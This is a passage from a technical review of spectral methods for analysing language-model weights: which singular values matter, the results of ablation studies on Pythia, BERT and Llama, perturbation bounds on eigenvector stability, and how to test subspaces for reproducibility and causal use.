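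The approximation tests used only the 125-million-parameter GPT-2, although the study's largest model has 1.3 billion parameters. Kimi K2's covariance matrices are only a little over twice as wide as the ones tested (7,168 compared with 3,072), but their spectra could have a quite different shape, and that shape determines how much truncation distorts the measures.

### Small singular values that the model uses

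An accurate truncation may still discard something the model needs. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for signs of learning in the largest and smallest singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each matrix's spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers. Training starts from such a matrix, so they treated departures from the law as evidence that training had changed that part of the spectrum.

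They then checked whether the departures from the random law are related to the data. They matched each input-side singular vector of a matrix to the most similar eigenvector of the activation covariance. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had similarities above 0.5, whereas a random direction in that 768-dimensional space would reach about 0.12. Vectors in the middle, where the spectrum followed the random law, had much lower similarity. The attention output matrices mostly looked random, with little similarity anywhere.

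A small singular value can be a sign of learning, depending partly on the matrix's shape. A random square matrix already has many singular values near zero, so finding one in a trained square matrix isn't evidence of learning. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the smallest singular values are about a third of the largest. A value far below that in a trained matrix of the same shape means that training has reduced how strongly the matrix responds to the corresponding input direction.

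To test whether such directions matter, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity the most. In the query, key and value matrices, the effect shrank steadily as the singular values got smaller. In the feed-forward matrices that widen and narrow the vector, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing several of the middle groups.

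One possible reason is that a direction's effect on the output depends on the variance of its input as well as its singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.3 and an input variance of 100 contributes 9 to the output variance, while one with a singular value of 1.5 and an input variance of 1 contributes 2.25. The similarity test doesn't distinguish covariance eigenvectors with high variance from those with low variance, so this explanation remains a guess.

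Some earlier studies found small singular values essential, while others found that removing them improved a model. Staats and colleagues propose that the effect of removing them depends on fine-tuning. They removed groups of singular values from BERT either before or after fine-tuning it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning refines the model mainly in the directions with small singular values, and warn that pruning an aligned model could undo its alignment.

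The experiment doesn't establish where fine-tuning stores its changes. A model pruned before fine-tuning can repair the damage during fine-tuning, while a model pruned afterwards can't, and this alone could explain the difference in accuracy. Pythia's smallest singular values also mattered without any fine-tuning, and the researchers tested no aligned model. The finding that learning shows up at both ends of the spectrum is better supported, and it comes first in the abstract of the revised version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, published at NeurIPS.

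Improvements from pruning are also ambiguous. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cautiously suggests that deleting the smaller singular values may help by suppressing competing associations and noise. If so, better reasoning after pruning would not show that reasoning depends only on the large singular values.

A direction's rank does not show how large its contribution is. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines fine-tuning updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Some models learn a shortcut, a superficial cue that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. Truncation experiments located the response to the shortcut in the update's low-ranked singular directions. Because the update's spectrum was broad, those directions still made up a non-negligible part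 of the update.

### A "tail" made of the largest singular values

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, September 2026) uses "tail" in the opposite sense, to mean the upper tail of the distribution of singular values, which is the largest 1% in each matrix or attention head. In a head with 128 dimensions, this is two directions. The largest 1% hold 31% to 41% of the squared Frobenius norm, depending on the model. Only two control experiments removed the smallest singular values, so the other results don't show whether those values matter.

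The researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini, and tested each on five reasoning benchmarks. They chose 9 to 12 layers to edit in each model from the weights alone, before looking at any benchmark results. The main edit deleted the top directions from the query and key matrices. The next table shows the effects of this edit and the controls on Llama's average score.

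| Edit | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | |
| Delete the top 1% of directions | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Delete them and insert random directions with the same singular values | 50.9 | 7.0 |
| Perturb the weights outside the top directions, matched for effect on activation size and the variance of attention scores | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Subtract random directions with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
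| Delete the bottom 1% of directions | 57.3 | 0.6 |

Deleting the bottom 1% is a poor control, since those directions hold less than 0.1% of the squared norm. The random perturbation with the same singular values is a much better control because it changes the weights by the same total amount. Deleting the learned directions did more damage than the average of five such perturbations in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the difference remained statistically significant in 18 of them after correction for multiple tests. The damage also grew smoothly with the size of the edit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, halving the top singular values lowered Llama's score by 11.0 points, and deleting them lowered it by 25.1.

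The researchers take the insertion experiment as evidence that the learned orientation of the top directions is responsible for the effect, but the result in the table is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The insertion edit removes exactly the same learned directions as plain deletion and then adds random ones, so it should do at least as much harm, yet it did less than a third as much. Restoring the lost norm does not fully explain the difference, because enlarging the remaining singular values after deletion barely changed the GSM8K score. There are also smaller inconsistencies, such as an average loss for the query-key edit on Llama of 22.8 points in one table and 19.5 in another. These models are probably unusually sensitive to deletion of the top directions, but the explanation needs a replication that resolves the insertion result.

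Deleting the bottom half of the query and key directions left Llama's GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 57.9 compared with 57.8. The published rescaling factor implies that this half holds only about 6% of the squared norm. The result is consistent with the findings of Staats and colleagues, who saw damage when they removed the bottom of the spectrum in Pythia's feed-forward matrices but found that the lower directions mattered less in the query and key matrices. Whether a truncation is safe can therefore depend on the type of matrix.

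The choice of test matters at least as much. Deleting the top query and key directions raised Llama's perplexity on encyclopedia text by only 0.10 but lowered its GSM8K score by 25 points. An analyst who checked only perplexity would have called this edit harmless. Shihab and colleagues examined 400 answers and found that binding errors, in which the model attaches a number or intermediate result to the wrong person or object, had risen by 21 percentage points. Outside mathematics, accuracy at identifying which earlier name or thing a phrase refers to in a long text fell from 73.6 to 61.8, while the score on a common-sense benchmark fell by only 1.9 points.

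All the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a mixture of experts. The same kind of edit lowered GSM8K scores by 21 to 24 points in two models trained further after pretraining, one on instructions and the other on mathematics.

### Why directions are less stable than values

Suppose an analyst has a symmetric matrix $C + E$ instead of the true matrix $C$, where $E$ is the error from sampling, sketching or rounding. Write $\lVert E\rVert$ for its spectral norm. A theorem by Hermann Weyl guarantees that no eigenvalue moves by more than $\lVert E\rVert$. The corresponding guarantee for directions, a form of the Davis-Kahan theorem, also depends on the gap $\delta_i$ between an eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour:

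$$|\hat\lambda_i - \lambda_i| \le \lVert E\rVert, \qquad \sin\theta_i \le \frac{2\,\lVert E\rVert}{\delta_i},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the true and the estimated direction. With an error of 0.002 and a gap of 0.02, the sine is at most 0.2, so the direction is off by no more than about 12 degrees. If the gap is also 0.002, the bound is 2. A sine never exceeds 1 anyway, so this guarantees nothing.

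A matrix with two nearly equal eigenvalues shows that the danger is real:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.502 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.500 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} -0.002 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.002 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum has the same two eigenvalues, 0.500 and 0.502, but they have swapped eigenvectors. So the estimated leading direction is perpendicular to the true one, even though the estimated spectrum is exact. An off-diagonal error with the same norm would turn the leading direction by 32 degrees and change each eigenvalue by only 0.0012.

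In the 1/i example, the gap below the $i$-th eigenvalue is $1/(i(i+1))$, which shrinks quickly. With an error of 0.002, the theorem guarantees accuracy within 12 degrees for only the first 6 directions, and gives no guarantee beyond the fifteenth. The fifteenth eigenvalue is still accurate to 3%. A truncated decomposition would return 256 directions from this matrix, all printed to the same number of digits, but 241 of them would have no guarantee. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so halving it takes four times as many tokens.

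These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are often smaller. The theorem also needs an estimate of $\lVert E\rVert$. A Frequent Directions sketch comes with a limit on its error, and checking a randomised SVD with fresh random vectors gives a similar limit, but neither includes sampling error. Some approximations are too crude for the theorem to help. For example, the error in the block-diagonal Hessian of the small Qwen model was nearly as large as the quantity being approximated.

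### Subspaces, seeds and causal tests

Directions that are unstable individually can still span a stable subspace. If the two eigenvalues near 0.5 are followed by a third of 0.3, a gap of 0.2 separates the first two from the third. An error of 0.002 then tilts the plane spanned by the first two directions by at most about one degree, however much they rotate within it. An analyst should therefore cut the list of directions at a large gap and report the span of those above the cut. If there is no large gap, any cut-off is arbitrary, and the analyst should show results for several.

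To measure whether a subspace is reproducible, the analyst can divide the texts into two random halves and compute the leading $k$ directions from each. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two sets of directions, the singular values of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest cosine is the most important because it corresponds to the largest angle. It is also useful to compare the cosines with chance, since two random 256-dimensional subspaces of Kimi K2's residual stream have an average squared cosine of 0.036.

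Repeating a randomised SVD with a new random test matrix shows how much the result varies because of the algorithm's own randomness. But two runs on the same tokens can agree closely and still share the same sampling error, so checking for that error requires new texts as well. For a learned dictionary, the test has to compare separately trained dictionaries, as in Delisle and Tan's tests.

An analyst needs a causal test to show that the model uses a subspace, even a stable one. The simplest test is to delete the subspace, run the model on a task and compare the loss with the loss after deleting random subspaces. Shihab and colleagues provide a good template for the controls. Their random subspaces match the original's number of directions and singular values, and a separate perturbation matches its effect on activations. However, they use only five random controls, and they note that their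 confidence intervals apply only to those five. Scaling the subspace down in steps adds information, because a real effect should usually grow with the size of the edit.

The result can also depend on which matrix the analyst decomposes. A head's attention scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, but the main edit removed the top directions of each matrix separately. The largest principal angle between the subspace this edit changed and the top subspace of the product was typically 38.5 degrees, compared with 72.5 degrees for random directions. An edit fitted to the product reduced the angle to 22 degrees, and scores fell by a further 2.6 to 3.2 points.
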